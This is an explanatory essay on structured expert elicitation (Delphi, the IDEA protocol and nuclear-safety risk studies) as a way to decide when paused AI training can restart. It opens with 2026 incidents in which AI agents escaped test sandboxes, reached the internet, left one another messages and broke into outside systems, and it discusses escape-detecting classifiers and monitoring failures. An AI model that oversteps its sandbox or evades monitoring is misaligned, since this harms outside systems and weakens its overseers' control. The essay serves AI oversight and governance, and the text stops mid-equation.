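# Structured expert elicitation for deciding when an AI pause can end

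## The judgment that ends an AI pause

Structured expert elicitation is a method for obtaining probabilities from specialists when a decision depends on something nobody can yet measure. The specialists work under a written protocol that sets the exact questions, the rules for discussing them, how the answers are combined and what records the organizers must keep. Nuclear engineers, volcanologists and climate scientists have used the method for decades. Events in 2026 suggested that it could also help decide when a pause in the training of artificial intelligence can end.

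Training is the process that produces an AI model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large quantities of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it practices tasks and receives a reward for success. Companies use "the frontier" to mean their most capable models and the work of building the next ones. A pause stops some or all of that work. An alarming event is enough to start a pause, but to end one, somebody has to find that the danger has fallen far enough and then decide to resume. A resumption judgment is the decision that paused AI training may restart, together with the finding of fact it is based on.

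### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they exploited a shared service for installing software packages, used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Early evidence also suggested that Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release.

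OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) described what had changed. The company had begun to require stronger sandboxes, had cut riskier work off from the internet, and had extended automated monitoring to all RL training in which its stronger models use tools. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, the company expected them to pause the run. The monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold while the company used smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the models behave as their makers intend. OpenAI did not state how much evidence would be enough, and it named no outside body whose approval it needed. On August 26, it promised clearer rules on who could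 stop a run "or approve restarting it".

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests, because an outside evaluator's test environment was unintentionally connected to the internet. On August 4, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported another case from its own testing. Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices, for several weeks. Mills and Sabin (2026) point out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had earlier argued it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety guardrails. Anthropic told them it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes.

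By August 31 most of that training was running again. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a new classifier, a program that detects attempts to probe or escape the environment. Some high-risk environments stayed shut until staff could review them by hand, and others until the classifier was improved. Anthropic was then still planning an independent review of the incidents by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It later signed an agreement giving METR wide access for eight weeks, but most of the training had restarted before METR could report.

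OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. In a statement carried by KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Training restarted on October 1, within a week of that announcement, and the public learned of the restart on October 23. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had barred internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, had separately found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards,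 but they had not verified the fixes.

Each of these accounts lists things the company did, and an outsider with access could check most of them, such as whether a sandbox has an internet connection. Showing that the remaining danger is small enough is harder, and neither company set out its reasoning on this in a form that anyone else could test. OpenAI came closest to asking for that reasoning when, during the second pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a written argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risk. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said that the summer's changes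 were a good first step but that the field needed something predictable and verifiable in place of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### What the calls for a wider pause leave open

Those pauses covered parts of one company's work for days or weeks. Several proposals go much further, and they too leave the ending to judgment. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this will be done safely and controllably, along with strong public support. Requiring scientific consensus is appealing because it takes the decision away from the companies, but the statement provides no way to tell when that consensus exists. It doesn't specify whether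 the relevant scientists are those who build AI models, those who study their safety, or some wider group, or what share of them would have to agree. It also doesn't specify how much risk they could accept and still call the development safe, though hardly any scientist would put the chance of disaster at exactly zero.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has drafted an international agreement in far more detail. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computation used in a training run and tracks AI chips to catch violations. The training limits are numerical, but ending the halt depends on a finding that AI development can go ahead without catastrophic risk, which cannot be reached by counting chips or computations.

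In June 2026, Anthropic called for agreed conditions under which laboratories could lift a pause. A commentary from Fudan University stresses that the call also requires well-resourced laboratories in different countries to act under the same conditions. The wording of those conditions therefore matters more than it would for a company ending its own pause, because rivals in two countries need a test that each can apply to the other.

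By September the leaders of the largest American AI companies had publicly endorsed slower development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, doubted whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. Such access would let outsiders see the evidence, but they would still need a way to reach a verdict from it.

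In its latest delay, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it then had, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The explanation gives a minimum length and a purpose for the pause, but not the result that would show Anthropic had reached the standard. Amodei also called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The decision to resume therefore carries two risks. An early restart exposes people to the danger that prompted the pause, and a late one may give the lead to a less careful developer.

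### A number or a panel

One response is to replace judgment with a numerical rule. Anthropic has adopted a small one. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that improves later models. Anyone with access to the dates can check compliance, but the wait ends after 14 days regardless of what the company has learned about the model.

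A rule tied to the model's behavior seems better, but the July incident at OpenAI shows how it could fail. Suppose the company had promised to restart once a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test runs, and its model did so in 2 out of 100 (both figures are invented). After the incident, OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The tests in which the break-in occurred lacked those protections. A hundredfold drop would bring the rate to 2 in 10,000, which is within the limit, even though the model itself had not changed. The engineers could have met the rule honestly and still learned little about the next training run.

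A strict count of incidents can also be too cautious. When Anthropic searched transcripts of its own tests, it found models making use of misconfigured sandboxes, though none had compromised anything outside them. A rule requiring zero incidents would have treated each of those cases the same as a compromise of an outside system.

The alternative is to ask capable people what they think, and the same July incident includes an example of such a judgment. On July 4, heavy activity by AI agents knocked out OpenAI's package service. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked one route of attack, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then restarted its hacking tests. By July 8 the agents had regained internet access and rebuilt their message board, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems. The decision to restart the tests was a small-scale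 version of the decision to end a pause, and it was wrong. In late May, an internal team had seen forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. This evidence was vital, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what it meant.

Informal judgment also makes it hard to tell afterwards who had seen the danger. OpenAI's account contains no estimate, made before the tests restarted, of how likely the agents were to get out again. If one engineer had written down 2 percent and another 40 percent, the company would have learned something on July 8 about whose estimates to trust, as well as that the decision was bad.

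Combining people and rules does not by itself remove these faults. When Anthropic overhauled its RL environments in the spring of 2026, it used automated monitors to flag defective environments and human reviewers to judge the flags. Anthropic later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer, and that the monitors had missed other flawed environments.

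### Judgment under rules

Structured expert elicitation still relies on human judgment but constrains it through controlled discussion, scoring, and criteria fixed in advance. Controlled discussion means that experts write down their answers and reasons privately before they hear anyone else's, and revise them only after seeing what the others wrote. An engineer who had noticed the message board in May would have put that on paper before a senior colleague's confidence could make it seem unimportant. Scoring means testing the experts on questions from their own field whose answers the organizers already know or soon will, so that accuracy can count for more than rank or eloquence. Fixing criteria in advance means publishing, before the answers come in, the result that would permit a restart. A company then has to meet that threshold or openly change it, whereas a promise to resume "only when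 we are confident" lets it decide later what confidence requires.

If the organizers also keep full records, an outsider can reproduce the determination and see which inputs led to it. The determination could still be wrong, because a whole panel can share a mistake, but critics can use the records to find the mistake and argue about it.

The method also separates two questions that the companies' statements treat as one. Experts can estimate how likely a given harm is if training restarts, but how much of that likelihood society should accept is a choice of values, which belongs to whoever is responsible for the decision. Amodei wrote, in a passage that Lotz quotes, that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". The responsible authority therefore has to set a risk limit, the highest probability of a stated harm that it will accept.

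Experts in these exercises often give a probability distribution, not just a best guess. The distribution spreads their belief across all the values a quantity might take, and experts are commonly asked for three points on it. For example, a commuter might estimate how long tomorrow's trip to work will take. She thinks it is as likely to take more than 35 minutes as less, so 35 is her 50th percentile, or median. She sees a one in twenty chance that it will take less than 25 minutes, her 5th percentile, and a one in twenty chance that it will take more than 70, her 95th. Her 90 percent range therefore runs from 25 to 70 minutes. It extends further above the median than below it because a breakdown can add an hour to the trip, while good luck can't save nearly that much.

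An expert's high and low estimates can matter more than the median. Suppose two experts estimate how many times AI agents will escape their sandboxes in the three months after a restart, and the authority will accept at most a 5 percent chance of more than 30 escapes. Both experts give a median of 3, so a panel that reported only best guesses would show them in full agreement. But one puts her 95th percentile at 12, and the other puts his at 400. Her estimate meets the limit because she sees only a 5 percent chance of more than 12 escapes. His does not, because he sees a 5 percent chance of more than 400, plus whatever chance he gives to a number between 31 and 400.

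Whether either of them deserves belief depends partly on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days when she gives rain a 70 percent chance. Similarly, a well-calibrated expert's 90 percent ranges should contain the true answer about nine times in ten, so she should miss about two of 20 unrelated questions. An expert who misses nine has almost certainly been drawing the ranges too narrowly, since a well-calibrated one would miss that many or more less than once in ten thousand such tests.

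Experts can be well calibrated without being informative. In a city where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A single forecast also provides very little evidence about calibration, because events given a 10 percent chance sometimes happen. Judgments about whether to end a pause will be rare, and the worst outcomes may leave nobody alive to score them. Evidence about the experts' calibration therefore has to come from other questions, whose answers will be known sooner.

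## Anonymous rounds and controlled discussion: the Delphi method

Scoring experts is of little use if their answers aren't really their own, which is often the case in ordinary meetings. Suppose six engineers at a company meet to discuss whether training can restart. The head of security speaks first and puts the chance of another escape at 2 percent. An engineer who had thought it was 20 percent may defer to him because he is senior. She may also anchor on his figure, starting from 2 percent and adjusting too little. Once three colleagues have given figures close to his, she would have to oppose a majority in public. She says 4 percent, so the minutes record that all six nearly agree.

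The Delphi method replaces the meeting with repeated rounds of anonymous answers. Between rounds, the experts learn what the group answered and, in the better versions, why. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, name four features that define the method: anonymity, repetition, controlled feedback, and a statistical average that serves as the group's answer. Anonymity weakens the influence of rank because panelists cannot tell which answers came from senior colleagues. Panelists give their first answers privately, so they cannot anchor on a figure someone else has already stated. Repetition lets them change their minds without embarrassment.

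### How a round works

In the classical version, the first round has no fixed questions. The experts write down which issues they think matter, and the facilitator running the exercise turns their replies into a questionnaire. Most organizers skip this step to save time and write the questions themselves. That would be a real loss when deciding whether to end an AI pause, because an expert could use the open round to raise a route to harm that the organizers had overlooked.

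Each expert then answers the questionnaire alone. The facilitator calculates the median and the quartiles, the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, and sends them to everyone without names. In the classical procedure, experts whose answers lie outside the quartiles may also have to explain, anonymously, why they disagree with the majority. Rowe and Wright would ask the whole panel for reasons, because two people can give the same figure for different reasons, and one person's reasons may be faulty. Everyone reads the summary and answers again.

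The facilitator stops when the answers have become stable, even if the experts still disagree. For example, the exercise ends if half the panel settles near 2 percent, the other half settles near 30 percent, and neither half moves in the next round. Rowe and Wright consider it a mistake to add rounds in the hope of making such a panel agree. They suggest that three structured rounds are generally enough, but the evidence is thin. In one experiment accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and in another it rose until the fourth. Experts also tend to drop out as the rounds go on. The final answer is the mean or median of the last round's answers, with every expert weighted equally.

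The facilitator decides when the answers are stable enough to stop. That discretion does little harm in a marketing forecast, but a facilitator employed by a company that wants to restart training could end the exercise after whichever round looked most favorable to restarting. To prevent this, the organizers would need to write down the stopping rule before the first answers arrived.

### Seven experts and the atomic bomb

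The method came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. RAND staff had earlier tried to combine the predictions of horse-racing handicappers, which they could check within a day. Around 1951, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer took up a question whose answer nobody could check. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs like those dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and after several more questionnaires the range had narrowed to between 167 and 360.

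The study stayed secret for about a decade. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), the published account, gives the method's purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. The experiment produced a consensus but could not show that it was reliable, because the true number of bombs remained unknown. The experts may have corrected one another's mistakes, or they may have drifted toward the middle of a range that was wrong to begin with.

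This convergence was typical. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported that in most of RAND's trials a wide spread of first answers narrowed steadily from round to round. A resumption judgment would resemble the bomb question in that, if the authority keeps the pause in place, nobody will learn what an early restart would have done.

### Delphi against meetings and averages

Testing whether Delphi makes groups more accurate requires questions whose answers can be checked. Many experiments used almanac questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter, and others used short-range forecasts. One alternative to Delphi is an ordinary meeting. Another, which takes less effort, is to ask several people separately and average their answers. This is almost the same as stopping a Delphi exercise after its first round.

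Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), counted 12 studies in which Delphi beat the simple average, two in which it lost and two in which they tied. But only five of the 12 reported significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may have analyzed the same data. In another five, Delphi did better more often than not, or by too little to rule out chance. The remaining two found that it helped only under certain conditions.

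Parenté and colleagues found that Delphi panelists became more accurate over rounds when they predicted when an event would happen, but not when they predicted whether it would. A panel advising on whether to end an AI pause would face many questions of the second kind. Jolson and Rossow set up separate panels of computing staff and naval personnel. Each panel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from its own field and less accurate on questions from outside it. "AI expert" may therefore be too broad a qualification, since someone who knows how to train a model does not necessarily know how an intruder gets through a network.

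The results were also clear in the two studies where Delphi did worse. In an experiment by Gustafson and colleagues, the final Delphi answers were worse than the first-round averages on seven of eight items. Boje and Murnighan found that panels became less accurate over the rounds on three of four items.

Rowe and Wright count five studies in which Delphi did better than ordinary meetings, one in which it did worse, and two ties. In a ninth study, Delphi did better on almanac questions and worse on forecasts. The 1999 review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, such as one in which people estimate privately, talk face to face, and estimate privately again. The evidence for giving a group some structure is therefore clearer than the evidence for Delphi's particular rules.

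Most of the experiments tested a weak version of the method. The panelists were usually students, the questions often had nothing to do with what they knew, and the feedback was often just an average. Rowe and Wright compare this to testing whether dogs are faster than cats by racing a Pekinese instead of a greyhound. This is a fair defense against the unfavorable results, but it also weakens the favorable ones, since many of those came from simplified versions too. The meetings used for comparison were just as artificial. Colleagues who have worked together for years know whose opinion to trust on which subject, so Rowe and Wright concede that real meetings might do better than laboratory ones.

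A 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright helps explain why the method works. Some panelists answered again without feedback, others saw the group's averages, and a third set saw other people's reasons without the averages. The third set improved most. They changed their forecasts less readily than the others, but their changes tended to be toward the truth. The larger changes in the other two conditions showed no such tendency. The more accurate panelists also moved less than the rest, which pulled the group's average toward them.

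### False consensus

Sackman (1974), who worked at RAND, was Delphi's most thorough critic. His report for the Air Force, *Delphi Assessment*, recommended that institutions stop using the conventional method until it had been scientifically established. He objected above all to treating agreement at the end of a Delphi exercise as evidence of anything. Panelists know that the organizers will publish the median as the best estimate, so seeing it after the first round in effect gives them the "correct" answer. Anyone who stays far from it has to go through the same tedious questionnaire again.

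Sackman compared this to an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. A fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move, and people who estimate the movement alone give widely different answers. When they hear one another's estimates, they settle on a common figure within a few rounds, although the light has not moved. Dalkey's own results lent support to the analogy. Showing panelists only the medians brought them together as effectively as showing them medians and arguments, which suggests that the panels could converge without exchanging any evidence.

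An invented example shows how much a group's estimate can depend on what the facilitator sends back. Five engineers estimate how many of 100 training environments can reach the internet. A later audit finds that 30 can. Their first answers are 4, 5, 8, 10 and 28, so the median is 8. The engineer who wrote 28 explains that an old template lets environments reach the internet through a shared server, and that at least 25 environments use it. The facilitator circulates her explanation. The other four look up the template and raise their answers to 20, 22, 24 and 25, while she stays at 28. The median rises to 24, reducing the group's error from 22 to 6.

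Suppose instead that the facilitator sends only the median and the quartiles, which are 5 and 10. The engineer who wrote 28, the only one who knew about the template, sees that she is far from everyone else, assumes that she has missed something, and comes down to 12. The others settle at 6, 7, 8 and 9. The median is still 8, but the gap between the highest and lowest answers has shrunk from 24 to 6, so the panel looks much surer of a wrong answer. The mean has fallen from 11 to 8.4, which is less accurate. Written reasons would not always prevent this. If the engineer who wrote 4 had argued persuasively from a firewall that he wrongly believed covered every environment, he could have misled the whole panel.

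Sackman also thought the questions were too vague and the answers too quick. He timed himself as a panelist in a telephone company's Delphi study and completed 207 items in 65 minutes, or 19 seconds each. He also argued that the studies in Delphi's favor had handicapped the face-to-face groups. In a dissertation that Delphi's supporters often cited, those groups had no leader and had to spend a fixed time on each item. He pointed to a 1970 study by Farquhar in which groups that met in person did substantially better than Delphi panels at a complex software estimate. This is only one study, but its task is closer to the work of an AI safety panel than estimating the diameter of Jupiter is.

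Helmer rejected Sackman's critique as based on misconceptions, and in 1975 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to the responses. Rowe and Wright's later work offers a more useful reply. If the facilitator circulates reasons and ends the rounds once answers are stable, a panelist with a good argument has no need to give in, and their 1996 experiment suggests that the more accurate panelists mostly don't. But that reply defends a different procedure from the one Sackman attacked. He was largely right about feedback that consists only of averages. Rowe and Wright report experiments in which panelists who saw the group's answers did no better, and sometimes did worse, than people who simply answered a second time.

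*The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* points out that, even when experts agree honestly, the share who give an estimate need not match the probability that the estimate is correct. If nine of ten panelists consider a restart safe, the probability that it is safe may not be 90 percent. To judge a consensus, an outsider needs the first-round answers and the reasons for each change. If the panel's answers converged sharply without anyone offering a new argument, the panelists probably just conformed.

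### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure that drops consensus as a goal. It grew out of the Australian government's requests for help with decisions on biosecurity, the protection of the country against foreign pests and diseases. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe how to run it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*.

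Experts first investigate the questions and answer them alone. For a quantity, each expert gives four figures in a fixed order:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. how confident the expert is, usually from 50 to 100 percent, that the truth lies between the first two figures

The extremes come first so that experts think about how the value could turn out very low or very high before they have a best guess to anchor on.

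Since one expert may be 60 percent confident in a range and another 95 percent, the analyst converts all the ranges to a common level, typically 80 or 90 percent. If L is the lowest value, U the highest, B the best guess, C the stated confidence and S the common level, then

new lower end = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper end = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an engineer guesses that 10 training environments can reach the internet, and is 60 percent confident that the true number is between 4 and 30. To convert this to a 90 percent range, the analyst multiplies each endpoint's distance from the best guess by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower end becomes 10 − 9 = 1 and the upper end 10 + 30 = 40. Experts are asked to state their own confidence level because earlier research found that they were less overconfident when they did. An expert who thinks the stretched range misrepresents her view can correct it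 in the second round.

The four figures are not a full probability distribution. The protocol doesn't specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or the most likely value, or how the remaining probability is split between the two ends. An authority with a risk limit of, say, a 5 percent chance of more than 30 escapes needs to know the probability at the upper end, so it would have to add a question. For a single event that may or may not happen, experts give only a lowest, a highest and a best probability, because few people can say how confident they are in their own degree of belief.

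After the first round, the experts see one another's answers under code names and discuss them, by email or in person. The facilitator asks what could make the true value high or low, identifies different readings of the question, and encourages the experts to test one another's evidence. Everyone then answers again in private, with no need to agree, and the analyst usually takes the plain average of the lower bounds, of the best guesses and of the upper bounds. The experts can exchange arguments more fully than in classical Delphi, but they lose some protection against being swayed by eloquent colleagues.

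In one of the guide's examples, a group estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count on each short tow across a reef. All but one member gave a best guess of 0.50 or less, but the remaining guess was so high that the average was 10.16. After discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14. The group could have achieved most of this improvement without discussion by using the median of the first guesses, which was no higher than 0.50.

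Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the procedure on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers would be known within months. Seventy-six people answered the first round and 58 completed the second, in eight randomly assigned groups that discussed the questions by email for ten days. The groups' 80 percent ranges contained the truth for about 69 percent of the questions before the discussion and 77 percent afterwards, a gain of one question out of the 13 that the researchers could score. The ranges were no wider on average after the discussion. Six of the eight groups also made more accurate best estimates. These gains are modest, and when discussion shifted a group's best estimate, it moved toward the truth only about half the time. The study had no control group that answered twice without discussion,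 so answering a second time may explain part of the improvement.

Averaging the answers improved accuracy more than discussing them did. In the second round, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three quarters of the individuals. Combining the answers of all 58 people gave no better result than a typical group of five to nine, which is encouraging for a field with few specialists. Neither years of experience nor participants' ratings of their own expertise predicted who would be accurate, so a company would have had little reason to expect better answers from a panel chosen by seniority.

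Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, had five groups of five people use IDEA to judge whether 25 published findings in the social and behavioral sciences had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. The groups classified 84 percent correctly. In earlier research, a simple survey had reached 86 percent on another set of findings, so the result does not show that discussion improved accuracy. Wintle, Smith and colleagues also describe a case in which experts without the protocol forecast the outcomes of five repeated cancer experiments. Of their forecasts, 73 percent predicted success, but none of the five experiments succeeded. Discussion can bring out what one panel member knows, but it cannot supply knowledge that all the members lack.

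The Delphi method can repair a badly worded question if someone notices the problem. The agencies that collected the reef data had reviewed all 14 questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous enough to produce widely different answers, and the facilitator had to rewrite them between rounds. Nobody could score a third question, on the number of stranded turtles, because the method of counting strandings changed during the study.

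## Defining questions and documenting answers: the record in nuclear safety

The reef experts learned most of the true answers within months, but engineers who estimate the risk of a nuclear reactor may never learn theirs, because the accidents that matter most may never happen. In the 1970s the US government still wanted a figure for that risk. Over the next 25 years its regulators learned, largely from their critics, how to let others inspect the judgments behind such a figure. They split a large question into small ones and recorded who answered each one and their reasons.

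### The Reactor Safety Study

The nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led the first full attempt, the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), published in 1975. His team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches wherever a safety system may work or fail. A fault tree works backward from the failure of one system to the faults in valves, pumps and wiring that could cause it.

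Multiplying the probabilities along one branch of an event tree gives the probability of the accident that branch describes. Suppose a pipe breaks at a reactor once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building leaks in one of ten such cases. The reactor would release radioactive material by this route once in a million years.

Multiplying the failure probabilities underestimates the risk of joint failure if the failures share a cause. If two cooling pumps each fail one time in 100 and their failures are unrelated, both fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from the loss of a shared power supply, which stops both pumps, both fail slightly more than one time in 1,000. The same mistake is possible with a sandbox and its monitor if one software flaw can disable both.

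The study met fierce criticism. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, appointed the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review group whose members held very different views on nuclear safety. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The study team had too little data, had handled failures with a common cause badly and had used some incorrect statistical methods. Other choices erred toward caution, such as giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident.

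On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were. In *WASH-1400* (1981), Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche later recalculated the bounds for deaths soon after an accident. Rasmussen's team had given an uncertainty factor of 4 for the number of deaths and 5 for their probability. After allowing for what the team had left out, Erdmann and his coauthors put the factors at 15 and 20. For an estimated probability of 1 in a million, a factor of 5 gives a range from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 200,000, and a factor of 20 gives a range from 1 in 20 million to 1 in 50,000. An authority with a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 would accept the first range but have to worry about the second, because its upper end exceeds the limit.

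Lewis and colleagues' other main complaint was about the study's documentation. They found the study "inscrutable" because a reader could hardly follow any calculation from beginning to end. Outside reviewers therefore had trouble checking it, and they thought only thorough outside review could give anyone confidence in a study this large. Most officials read only the executive summary, which did too little to convey the uncertainty. Some people had used the summary to argue that reactor risks were acceptable.

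The Commission partly rejected the study in 1979. That March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and the reactor lost coolant. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had listed small losses of coolant and human error among the important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis's group had complained that the priorities of the Commission's research and regulatory staff did not adequately reflect that finding. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the accident with restoring the study's reputation. The accident vindicated the team's list of dangers but gave much weaker support to its probability estimates, since one accident is compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

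### Splitting an accident into questions

Rasmussen's successors also relied on expert judgment. The consulting firm Pickard, Lowe and Garrick reviewed this practice for the regulator and found that most analyses depended on the experts' common sense and made little use of specialists in eliciting probabilities. The regulator's next large study, NUREG-1150, estimated the risk of severe accidents at five American plants. After critics attacked an early draft's use of experts, the analysts redesigned the procedure.

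The analysts began by choosing issues that could change the overall risk substantially and that existing data and computer models could not settle. They then chose experts with differing opinions, and wrote a statement of each issue so that everyone would answer the same question. The experts had training in expressing uncertainty as probabilities and avoiding common biases. Each then prepared an analysis, presented it to the rest of the panel and heard their objections. An interviewer elicited each expert's probabilities, and the reasons for them, only after this discussion.

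An invented example shows why the analysts went to this trouble. Two experts must say how likely a containment building is to rupture after a molten core breaks through the steel vessel around it. Asked directly, one says 7 percent and the other 16 percent, and there is little more to discuss. Suppose instead that they split the question by whether the vessel is still at high pressure when the core breaks through. Both think the building ruptures in 20 percent of high-pressure cases and 1 percent of low-pressure ones. The first expert expects high pressure 30 percent of the time, and the second expects it 80 percent of the time:

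first expert: 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.067

second expert: 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.162

They disagree only about how often the pressure stays high, so that is the question to gather evidence on. Each expert in NUREG-1150 could break an issue into parts in their own way. The analysts put each expert's parts back together, which they called recomposition, and then averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights. In the example, the average is about 11 percent. The experts then reviewed the results the analysts had derived from their answers.

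The question of whether AI training can restart could be split in a similar way, into how often the agents will try to leave their sandboxes, how often an attempt will succeed, and how often the monitors will miss a success until it has done harm. But an event tree omits whatever the analysts who draw it have not thought of. Lewis's group had warned that no event tree can be complete, and that analysts can at best show with reasonable assurance that what they omitted is small. A tree that OpenAI's staff drew up in June 2026 might well have had no branch for agents that leave one another messages in a package service.

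According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, the new process made possible the comprehensive uncertainty analysis that the 1975 study had lacked. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a revised draft of NUREG-1150 in April 1989 and requested a peer review because the results were to play a significant role in its policy on severe accidents. The final version followed in 1990. The analysts who elicited the accident frequencies found the results very useful but the process time-consuming and expensive.

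### Two studies of the same sites

While that work went on, two other groups were estimating how likely earthquakes were to shake nuclear plants in the eastern United States. The US Geological Survey had warned the regulator in 1982 that an earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, might occur elsewhere along the coast. The regulator paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to study 69 sites. The power companies paid their own research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), to study 56 of the same sites.

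Livermore asked 11 individual experts where earthquakes start and how often, and asked five others how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake. EPRI put the first question to six teams of geoscientists, and its own analysts answered the second by weighting several published models. Both studies produced curves showing the yearly probability that shaking at a site would exceed each level.

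The two groups ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's average probabilities were far higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude. Policy depended on those averages. When Livermore first investigated, it found that the groups had used different ground-motion models and minimum earthquake sizes, and had treated local soil differently. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, pointed out that this explained why the results differed but not why competent people had chosen such different inputs.

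The medians were much closer. The Department of Energy (1992) found that they generally differed by less than a factor of 2 at a peak acceleration of 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. The spread above the medians differed more. The 85th percentile was about 3.5 times the median in EPRI's study and about 11.2 times the median in Livermore's. Much of that difference came from the fifth ground-motion expert, without whom Livermore's ratio fell to 7.2.

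The mean is very sensitive to an answer like his when the answers span several powers of ten. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000. The mean is about 1 in 4,800, some 20 times higher, and it would hardly change if the four who agree all cut their estimates tenfold.

The fifth expert had derived his model from shaking recorded in the western states, and critics doubted that it fitted the eastern records as well as his colleagues' models did. The Department of Energy considered both studies' means too unreliable for its own nuclear sites, so it scaled up the medians by a factor calculated without the fifth expert. It had technical reasons for excluding him, and he later changed his model. But the department excluded him after seeing how his model affected the result, and an outsider would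 find it hard to rule out that this influenced the decision.

Livermore's other problem was a badly chosen question. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes of different sizes occur with the Gutenberg-Richter relationship:

log N = a − b × m

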